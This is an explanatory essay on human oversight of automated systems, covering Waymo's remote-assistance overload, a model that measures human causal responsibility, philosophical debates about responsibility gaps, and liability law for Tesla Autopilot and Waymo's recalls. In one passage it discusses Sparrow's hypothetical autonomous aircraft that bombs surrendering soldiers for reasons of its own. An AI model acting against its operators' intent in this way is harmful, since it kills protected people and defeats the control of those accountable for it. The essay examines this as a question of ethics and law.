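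The staffing calculation failed because it assumed that cars need help at different times. One event can put every vehicle outside its usual conditions at once, and the same software will make them all react the same way. Hiring more people is expensive, since even three times the staff could answer only 1,800 requests an hour. Cutting requests by 70% would be enough without any extra staff. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and after the power cut it began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

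The order in which staff answer requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck behind one, helping the ten first achieves nothing. Smith suspected that the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity. He also considered whether the power cut had disrupted the cars' wireless links, or whether the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the explanation that there were too many requests, but it does not include the number of requests or how long cars waited.

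### How much does the human contribute?

A supervisor may have the final say and still have little effect on what a system does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that effect, which it calls causal responsibility. The term means a person's contribution to outcomes, as distinct from moral blame or legal liability.

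Let *Y* be the system's recommendation and *Z* the action that follows. The human share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the action, meaning its uncertainty before the recommendation is known, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The human share is 0 if the supervisor always accepts the recommendation, because knowing it then removes all the uncertainty, and 1 if the recommendation has no influence on the action.

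Suppose a system recommends "go" and "stop" equally often, and its supervisor overrules both at the same rate. The share then depends only on that rate:

| Recommendations overruled | Human share |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% |

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling them apart, a rational human relied on it so much that the human share fell below 20%. In their model, it made no difference whether the human had to approve each attack or could only intervene to stop it. They conclude that keeping a human "in the loop" does not by itself give that person meaningful control.

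The share measures influence regardless of judgement, so a supervisor who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 100%. It is also an average over many decisions, so someone who overrules the system once in 10,000 decisions scores almost nothing, even if that intervention saves a life. A low score would therefore not have excused Vasquez for failing to brake, but Uber could have taken it as a warning that its supervisor usually had little to do. The weapon example also assumes a perfectly rational human who knows how good the machine is, and it ignores time pressure. A tired or hurried supervisor may contribute less than the model predicts.

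### When supervision works

Human supervision can work very well. Elish herself notes that highly automated aircraft have made air travel significantly safer overall. In Douer and Meyer's model, people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks or are better at choosing what to do. A hospital porter who has heard about the evacuation can usefully overrule a meal robot, but someone who sees only the robot's map and confidence score has little to add.

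Uber's changes after the crash made safety depend less on one person's attention. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, limited speed to 25 mph (40 km/h) and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber's software no longer waited before emergency braking and no longer discarded an object's history after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the new software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking at the lower speed, so the pause before braking that had left the decision to Vasquez was unnecessary, at least at that speed.

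Training helps too. Bainbridge suggested that supervisors control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

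How much an operator can rely on a supervisor depends mainly on how quickly a failure causes harm. Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down when stopping is simple and cheap. If the system can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. Failures that cause harm within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the system if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

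## When is an operator morally responsible for an outcome nobody predicted?

If a system fails too fast for anyone to stop it, any blame has to rest on something a person did earlier, such as designing the system, buying it or switching it on. Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if they had enough control over what happened and either knew the relevant facts or could have found them out.

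Suppose a parks manager runs an autonomous mower on a public lawn. The mower detects people with a heat-sensing camera, which works because skin is usually warmer than grass. Its developer tested it in air temperatures up to 28 °C. One afternoon the temperature reaches 34 °C and the grass is about as warm as skin. The mower injures the hand of a man asleep on the lawn, which nobody had predicted.

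The heat puts both conditions in doubt. The manager chose when and where to mow, but she relied on the mower to stop for people, and that afternoon it didn't. She may have known nothing about heat-sensing cameras, and months without an accident would have encouraged her to trust the machine.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals transfer control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do in normal use. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally do that.

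Machines that learn after delivery upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal choice came from data the rover gathered on Mars. The argument runs as follows:

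1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. Some machines learn in use, so their behaviour depends on experience that nobody chose or can fully inspect.
3. Neither the developer nor the operator can then predict or control what such a machine does in a particular case.
4. So neither is responsible for it, and blaming them would be unjust.

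Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines and therefore expects the gap to widen.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He argues that its programmers are not to blame if they disclosed that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could not predict, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is responsible in the way a gunner is responsible for a shell that lands off target, but this comparison gets weaker as the weapon makes more of its own choices. Nor can anyone blame the machine, because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using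 such weapons would be wrong.

The claim about machines still has defenders. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that to be responsible, a system would have to be aware of the consequences of its actions and make independent decisions. Sebastiano Panichella, who designs safety tests for robots and drones, says that language models arguably do make decisions. Hoffmann-Kolss replies that they imitate what they were taught and have no opinions or desires of their own.

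Both arguments for a responsibility gap cover fewer cases than they may seem to. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery, and his argument applies only to machines with something like beliefs and values. Matthias's argument relies heavily on machines learning while in use, but the mower's software had not changed since it left the factory.

The step from 3 to 4 is also doubtful. Somebody who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, or control it once it is off the lead, but is still to blame for the bite. Matthias says statistical predictions don't settle the question of responsibility, because they don't rule out errors. But a driver who speeds past a school knows only that an accident is more likely, and people don't accept that as an excuse.

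### Is starting the system enough?

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) places control at the moment of activation. He imagines a factory where robots alone build cars once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a substitute and the car differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only carried out a program that a human started. He then applies this to Sparrow's commander, who could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that it might make mistakes. On this view, the commander meets both conditions for blame when activating the weapon, even if its later behavior is unpredictable.

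Calderonio's own factory example counts against this reply. He concedes that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for the improvised car "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. Practically everyone who starts a machine knows, as the commander does, that errors are possible. If that were enough for blame, a manager who had checked the lawn, the weather and the manual would be as blameworthy as one who had checked nothing. The last human decision may also not be the most important one, as when a gardener starts the mower every morning on the manager's orders.

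Calderonio is right, though, that losing control later is not an excuse in itself. If a technician driving a Mars rover remotely could see a sandstorm coming and had time to park, the decision to keep driving was under the technician's control. Matthias therefore seems too quick to say that nobody is responsible if the rover falls into a hole during the storm because visibility is poor and the radio link is slow.

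### Foreseeing a kind of failure

An operator can be at fault for failing to prepare for something they knew they couldn't predict, such as what a robot arm will do after someone moves its camera. A builder who leaves a trench open beside a school is at fault in the same way, because they know what kind of accident to expect even if they don't know which child will fall in, or when.

Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe the kind of accident. Every accident is foreseeable under a description as broad as "something may go wrong", but none is under one as narrow as "the mower will injure a man asleep by the fountain at three o'clock". A sensible test is whether the description would have given the operator a reason to act differently. "The mower may miss people in hot weather" passes because it is a reason to mow at dawn. "Something may go wrong" fails because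 it gives the operator no guidance, except perhaps to stop using machines.

Under this test, an operator can still be at fault without having any idea how the failure would happen, if the possible harm is serious and the precaution is easy. "The mower may hit someone" leaves out the heat and the camera, but it is specific enough to justify walking across the lawn before mowing. Closing a busy park every other day all summer is much more disruptive, so the manager would need better evidence of danger to be at fault for keeping it open.

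### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

It may also be a mistake to look for only one person to blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), describes a car whose software speeds up when the road looks clear. Its engineer, Carol, did not realise that the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it, and neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

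A person is answerable in this sense if they caused a type of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they were not at fault. Kiener borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to walk away and say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

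Matthias and Sparrow ask who deserves blame. Kiener addresses a different question, allowing people to avoid blame by showing that they took due care. If Carol and Dan both do so, the victims get an explanation from each of them but have nobody to blame. Those explanations are still far better than silence, and may be what many victims most want, but they are closer to accountability than to blame.

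An operator could also accept responsibility beforehand, for example by signing a directive of the kind Devitt proposes. Sparrow considers holding the commander who orders a weapon's use responsible, but objects that officers would risk punishment for things they could not control. Signing can commit someone to explain an accident or pay for it, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lacked. If signing were enough to make someone morally responsible, a company could deliberately create a moral crumple zone by having a junior employee sign for everything.

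### Could a gap be harmless?

Pessimists want to halt or cut back AI because of the responsibility gap, and optimists hope to bridge it. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects their shared assumption that technology creates such a gap. According to Calderonio, the philosopher Peter Königs also rejects it. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. The most plausible cases are the tragic choices in his title, where every option sacrifices something important and a human decision-maker would have to live with the result.

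Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But compensation does not resolve every moral question. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war will be accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

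It therefore matters how often nobody is to blame for an accident. If this happens with one mower accident in ten years, the town can compensate the victim and call it bad luck, but if it happened regularly with one type of machine, the manufacturers would have less reason to find out where that machine fails.

### Three versions of the same accident

Three versions of the mower accident make the positions easier to compare. In the first, the manager has read about the 28 °C limit and seen the forecast, but starts the mower anyway because there is a concert that evening. In the second, the limit is in the manual, but she has never opened it. In the third, the manual mentions no limit. She asks the developer about hot weather, and its staff assure her that the mower works all summer, although they have never tested it above 28 °C.

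| Position | She knew the limit | She never read the manual | She asked and got a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Manager responsible | Manager responsible | Developer responsible |
| Calderonio | Manager responsible | Manager responsible | Manager responsible |
| Blame for foreseeable kinds of failure | Manager to blame | Manager to blame | Manager not to blame if she took ordinary precautions |
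| Kiener | Manager and developer answerable | Manager and developer answerable | Manager and developer answerable |

The first version is easy to judge, and Sparrow would agree with the verdict, because he assigns responsibility to anyone who uses a system despite a limitation its makers have disclosed. The verdict is the same in the second version if it was reasonable to expect her to read the manual.

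They disagree about the third version. Under Matthias's candle rule, the developer is responsible because the mower did not do what the developer said it would. There would be a gap only if the mower had changed in use, perhaps by learning over the summer to ignore faint heat signals from sun-warmed benches. By Calderonio's reasoning, we should treat the manager who asked like the one who ignored the limit, which is hard to accept. Kiener would still expect her to meet the injured man and explain what she did, though she could show that she had taken care. Those who think gaps are harmless might compensate him and blame nobody, but here the developer can be blamed for making a promise about conditions it had never tested.

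### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, often without saying exactly what it means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They adapt both from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and intend them to apply to cars and other civilian systems as well.

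Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must also respond correctly if those facts change, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

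For the mower, the relevant reason is that nobody should get hurt. Tracking then requires the mower to stop if someone is lying on the grass and carry on if nobody is there. It does both at 20 °C, but at 34 °C it doesn't stop for someone lying on the grass, so it fails the tracking test in all three versions of the accident.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Tracing fails if the engineers know a machine's limits but think the customer is responsible for its use, while the customer feels responsible but overestimates what the machine can do.

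In the first version, the accident traces to the manager because she understood both the limit and her own role. In the second, it still traces to her because the manual put her in a position to understand them. In the third, it does not trace to her because she had false information, although she accepted her role. The developer's engineers could surely have worked out that a heat-sensing camera struggles when everything is equally warm. If one of them also recognised a share of responsibility for how customers used the mower, the accident traces to that engineer. If none of them did, it traces to nobody.

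The first version also shows why tracing isn't enough, because the man on the grass was injured even though the accident can be traced to a person who understood the risk. Meaningful human control requires both conditions, so the mower should not have been running in that heat, regardless of who was to blame.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action or stand nearby. The town could also restore tracking without changing the software, for example by putting a fence around the lawn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists.

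This definition of meaningful human control leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. A mower that stops for 999 out of 1,000 sleeping people might pass or fail, depending on the threshold. People can therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

### Using a system without understanding how it works

Most operators could not make sense of a neural network even if the developer showed it to them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, ask what such people can responsibly do. They focus on military commanders but mean their advice to apply more widely. By default, they advise against using an opaque system unless it clearly improves on a human or a more predictable machine. They say people should not use a system without at least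 a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious those could be. Someone with a little understanding, they add, should set tight limits on where and when it runs.

Wood and Rebera compare a good operator to an animal handler, who can tell from small signs what an animal is about to do. The parks manager could get to know her mower in this way by asking the developer which conditions it was tested in, following it around for a few weeks, and putting a dummy warmed to skin temperature in its path. Until she knew more, she could limit it to a fenced lawn at dawn. But familiarity, like testing, is limited to the conditions in which it was gained, so if she got to know the mower in April, she still knows little about how it behaves in a heatwave.

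They also treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up, so a commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only to avoid running out of judgement for other decisions. On this view, anyone who delegates tasks and still has plenty left at the end of the day has delegated too much. This discourages people from delegating out of habit, but it is risky advice for systems that fail in unexpected ways, because an operator who plans to finish the day exhausted has no judgement left to deal with such a failure. Tired people are also poor judges of how tired they are, so it would be wiser to keep some attention in reserve.

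### Does it help not to have asked?

The manager who never opened the manual might say that she can't have ignored a limit she didn't know about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar defence. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the choice to drink before driving. They apply the same reasoning to a pilot, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right response in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it.

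An operator who never asks for the design conditions is much like this pilot, and her ignorance generally does not excuse her. But how much she is to blame depends largely on how easily she could have found out. Pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must not make the necessary checks unduly difficult. If the developer buried the temperature limit on page 340 of the manual, or refused to disclose it, much of the blame shifts to the developer.

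It also matters whether asking would have helped. Suppose she never asked, but the developer would have told her that the mower had worked all summer. She was still careless, because she could not have known that the answer would be useless. But asking would not have prevented the injury to the man on the grass, so her failure to ask is a weak reason to blame her for it.

It is harder to judge an operator who never realised there was anything to ask. The drunk driver knew that drinking was dangerous, but this operator may never have knowingly taken a risk. If blame always required that, people who never thought about safety would escape it more easily than those who worried about safety and took a chance, which can't be right. A babysitter who never thinks to ask about allergies is at fault if any reasonable babysitter would have asked.

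The questions a reasonable person would ask depend on the job. Someone who runs machines with blades on public land should ask more than someone who buys a small mower for a private garden. If the town gave its manager no training and only told her to keep the grass short, the people who put her in charge share the blame.

Sometimes the developer does not know the design conditions either, as with many general-purpose AI agents. Under Wood and Rebera's default, an operator who asks and is told this should leave the system switched off, or use it only where a mistake would do little harm.

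## Who is legally liable when an automated vehicle meets conditions it cannot handle?

After a road accident, lawyers usually start by asking who was driving, because most traffic duties fall on the driver. With driver assistance, such as automatic steering and speed control, the driver is the human behind the wheel, who must watch the road throughout. Passengers in a driverless taxi have no such duty, so claims and penalties go mainly to the company that runs it. Other cars drive themselves in some conditions and prompt a person to take over in others, so legislators need a rule that fixes when responsibility passes to that person.

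Identifying the driver doesn't settle who must compensate the victim, whom the state may punish, or who must keep the car from doing the same thing again, and in several countries these are different parties.

### Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the human remains the legal driver. On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was using it on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing him. Tesla's manual recommended automatic steering for limited-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The Williston road had ordinary junctions, but the car still allowed Brown to use Autopilot there.

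In 2017 the NTSB, the US safety board, found that the probable cause of Brown's Tesla crash was the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed, because it let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance discouraged. In 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

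A limit on road type is fairly easy to enforce, since a car with satellite positioning and a good map can detect whether it is on a motorway or a country road. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it, according to the NTSB's 2020 report on a similar fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida. Under that argument, the driver is responsible for judging whether the system suits the road, although the developer knows far more about why a particular road is unsuitable.

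### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had dropped his phone and was bending to look for it as the car approached the end of the road, a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through the junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

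Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla, arguing that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had oversold the system. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, their lead lawyer told jurors that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in front of it.

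Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, and denied that a design defect caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. After the verdict, Tesla said no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and put the victims' losses at about $129 million. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the split as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had settled with both separately. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was therefore still legally the driver and mostly at fault,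 but that did not protect Tesla from a claim about the product it had sold him.

Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes. Without them, Tesla would owe less than the $60 million settlement that Electrek (2026) reports it had rejected. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals, so the verdict could still change.

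The Chamber and other business groups have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That concern is fair if juries can invent requirements after a crash, but this requirement was not new. The NTSB had recommended restrictions in 2017. That same year, General Motors began selling Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. It is harder to tell whether a restriction would have prevented this crash. McGee might have driven more attentively without Autopilot, or he might have reached for his phone anyway.

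Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court upholds liability, the states want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. That cap would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but $387 million if it counts the victims' total losses, in which case the $200 million punitive award would not change.

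Even if the verdict stands, it doesn't require Tesla to change its cars. Under the recall system, however, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and fix the defect for free. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million US cars and sent them a software update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was enough.

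### Waymo's two rounds of recalls

Waymo develops, operates and owns its robotaxis, which have no human driver to share the fault. It describes the first round of freeway problems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

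Waymo found two causes. Its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second can occur even when the sensors work, because a car can detect the cones and still treat driving between them as safer. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and on June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver.

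Waymo kept the recalled cars running on ordinary streets while it sent out new software, starting on June 16, and no car had to go to a workshop. ABC13's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrects the station's earlier report that Waymo was taking the cars off the road. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority, and slowed a car down when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. It began to return to freeways on June 25, though on July 30 *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) still described the Bay Area return as a few days away.

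The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes one case on November 5, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

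On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities too, and later that month filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so there was nobody to compensate, but the DMV could act before anyone was harmed.

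### Fixing a car by changing where it may drive

Waymo is still working on better software for closed lanes, and for now it is keeping its cars off freeways. It has narrowed its operational design domain so that every freeway is outside the design conditions, including the great majority with no lane closed. This gives up many safe trips to prevent a few dangerous ones. But a company can exclude freeways within hours because they are on the map, whereas a lane closure may not be on any map when the car arrives.

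Waymo told the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross. As a temporary measure until it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. These changes help when bad weather is forecast, but much less in a sudden cloudburst.

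Police hand signals are even harder to exclude, because an officer may start directing traffic at any junction. Waymo had to change the software instead, and Rivers reports that it did so before filing the recall.

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Potter also reports. The DMV's decision to restrict the cars is consistent with this figure, because cars that are safe on average can still fail in rare conditions such as closed lanes, where they put road workers at risk. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

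### Tickets for cars without drivers

Traffic penalties were designed for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no human driver. California had passed a law in 2024, AB 1777, that addresses this situation and took effect on July 1, 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours.

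The notice carries no automatic fine. It mainly gives the DMV evidence for decisions about the company's permit, and a permit restriction can cost a robotaxi company far more than a ticket. For a single violation, though, a company may face a lighter penalty than a motorist would. The law also lets emergency officials order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must send its cars that instruction within two minutes. Such an order might have helped during the San Francisco power cut that stranded Waymo cars.

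A person injured by a driverless car in California must still bring an ordinary claim for compensation, and usually prove that the company was negligent or the car was defective. Companies must have at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds to cover such claims.

### Handover rules in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role for a person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. This "user-in-charge" generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives during that time, though they still have duties such as insuring it and wearing a seat belt. If the car needs that person to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and allow time for a response. The immunity ends when that time runs out or the person takes control.

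An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or carmaker, answers to the government for how the car drives. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct problems, and suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It can also be prosecuted for giving false safety information or withholding information, with heavier penalties if somebody is then killed or seriously injured. If a car has no user-in-charge, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey.

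Under the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Neither Act yet protects anyone on an ordinary trip. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into operation in the second half of 2027, and until it authorises a car as self-driving, the human in the driver's seat is still legally the driver.

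Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has let drivers of certain cars turn their attention away from the road while the system drives. They must take over without delay when the car issues a demand to do so. They must also do so when they realise, or when obvious circumstances should make them realise, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The British immunity has no direct equivalent of this second duty and depends on whether the car has issued a demand.

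A 2021 amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if a "technical supervisor" oversees them. The supervisor doesn't have to watch a vehicle continuously but must be able to switch off its automated driving remotely and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. When the vehicle reaches its limits, it must stop in the safest place it can find. The vehicle's registered keeper, normally the company in the case of a taxi service, is liable for injuries even without fault, up to €10 million per accident when the vehicle was driving itself. The keeper must also insure the technical supervisor.

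### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will also change what victims can claim from developers. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

Under both versions of the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer that controls a car's updates can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, if an update caused the defect or if the company failed to supply an update needed for safety.

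An injured cyclist may be unable to prove that a neural network was defective. Courts will therefore be able to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume the car defective if the manufacturer refuses. They may also presume that the car was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant has shown that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

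Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced because somebody else, such as an inattentive driver, also contributed to the harm. Angulo and the Benavides estate could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, rather than the 33% share assigned to it in Florida, and Tesla could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. However, the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for injury and death.

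Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed it. The defence would be unlikely to cover a failure in fog, which engineers know well. It might cover a failure in some unfamiliar combination of conditions, but the manufacturer would have to show that existing knowledge could not have revealed the defect, not just that its own tests had missed it.

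### Sudden fog on a permitted road

Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h on a motorway where its developer allows it to operate. It enters a bank of fog that cuts visibility to 40 metres, and its monitor fails to detect the change. The car does not slow down, and it hits a recovery worker attending to a van stranded in the lane. At that speed the car covers 40 metres in 1.3 seconds and cannot stop within that distance, but a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the fog ahead.

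| Law and type of car | Who pays the worker | Who may be punished | Who must fix the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, driver assistance | Driver and, if the car is defective, manufacturer, each for its share | Driver; manufacturer through punitive damages | Manufacturer, by recall |
| California, driverless | Company, if negligent or if the car is defective | Company, through its permit | Company, by recall |
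| Britain, user-in-charge (planned for 2027) | Insurer, which may recover the money from the company | Company; not the user-in-charge | Authorised company |
| Germany, car with handover | Keeper's insurer, even without fault | Driver, if the fog was obvious | Manufacturer |
| Germany, driverless | Keeper's insurer, even without fault | Anyone personally at fault | Manufacturer |
| EU directive, in addition to national law | Manufacturer, if the car is defective | Nobody | Nobody directly, though a missing safety update can create liability |

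Because the car has not asked for help, a British user-in-charge would be immune from prosecution even if they had seen the fog, while a German driver who saw it would have to take over. The German rule makes use of a human who can see what the monitor missed, but it also allows prosecutors to blame a driver who was legally allowed to look away. Courts would have to decide how much fog a driver answering an email should notice. The British rule is clearer and gives the developer a stronger reason to improve the monitor, but it gives a person who sees the danger less legal reason to act.

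If the car does detect the fog but issues a transition demand only three seconds before the collision, the human may still not be responsible under a handover rule, because three seconds is little more than the average takeover time in experiments. The company should therefore remain responsible when a transition demand leaves the human no realistic chance to respond. German law similarly requires these cars to give the driver enough time to take over.

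Now suppose the car detected the fog immediately and braked as hard as was safe, but the fog was so sudden that no car or driver could have avoided the worker. There may be no defect and no negligence, so the worker could lose a claim in California and would get nothing under the EU directive. In Germany the keeper's insurer would still have to pay, and so would the British insurer if the car had caused the accident while driving itself. Neither country's compensation rules require anyone to be at fault, so a responsibility gap would not stop the worker from being paid.

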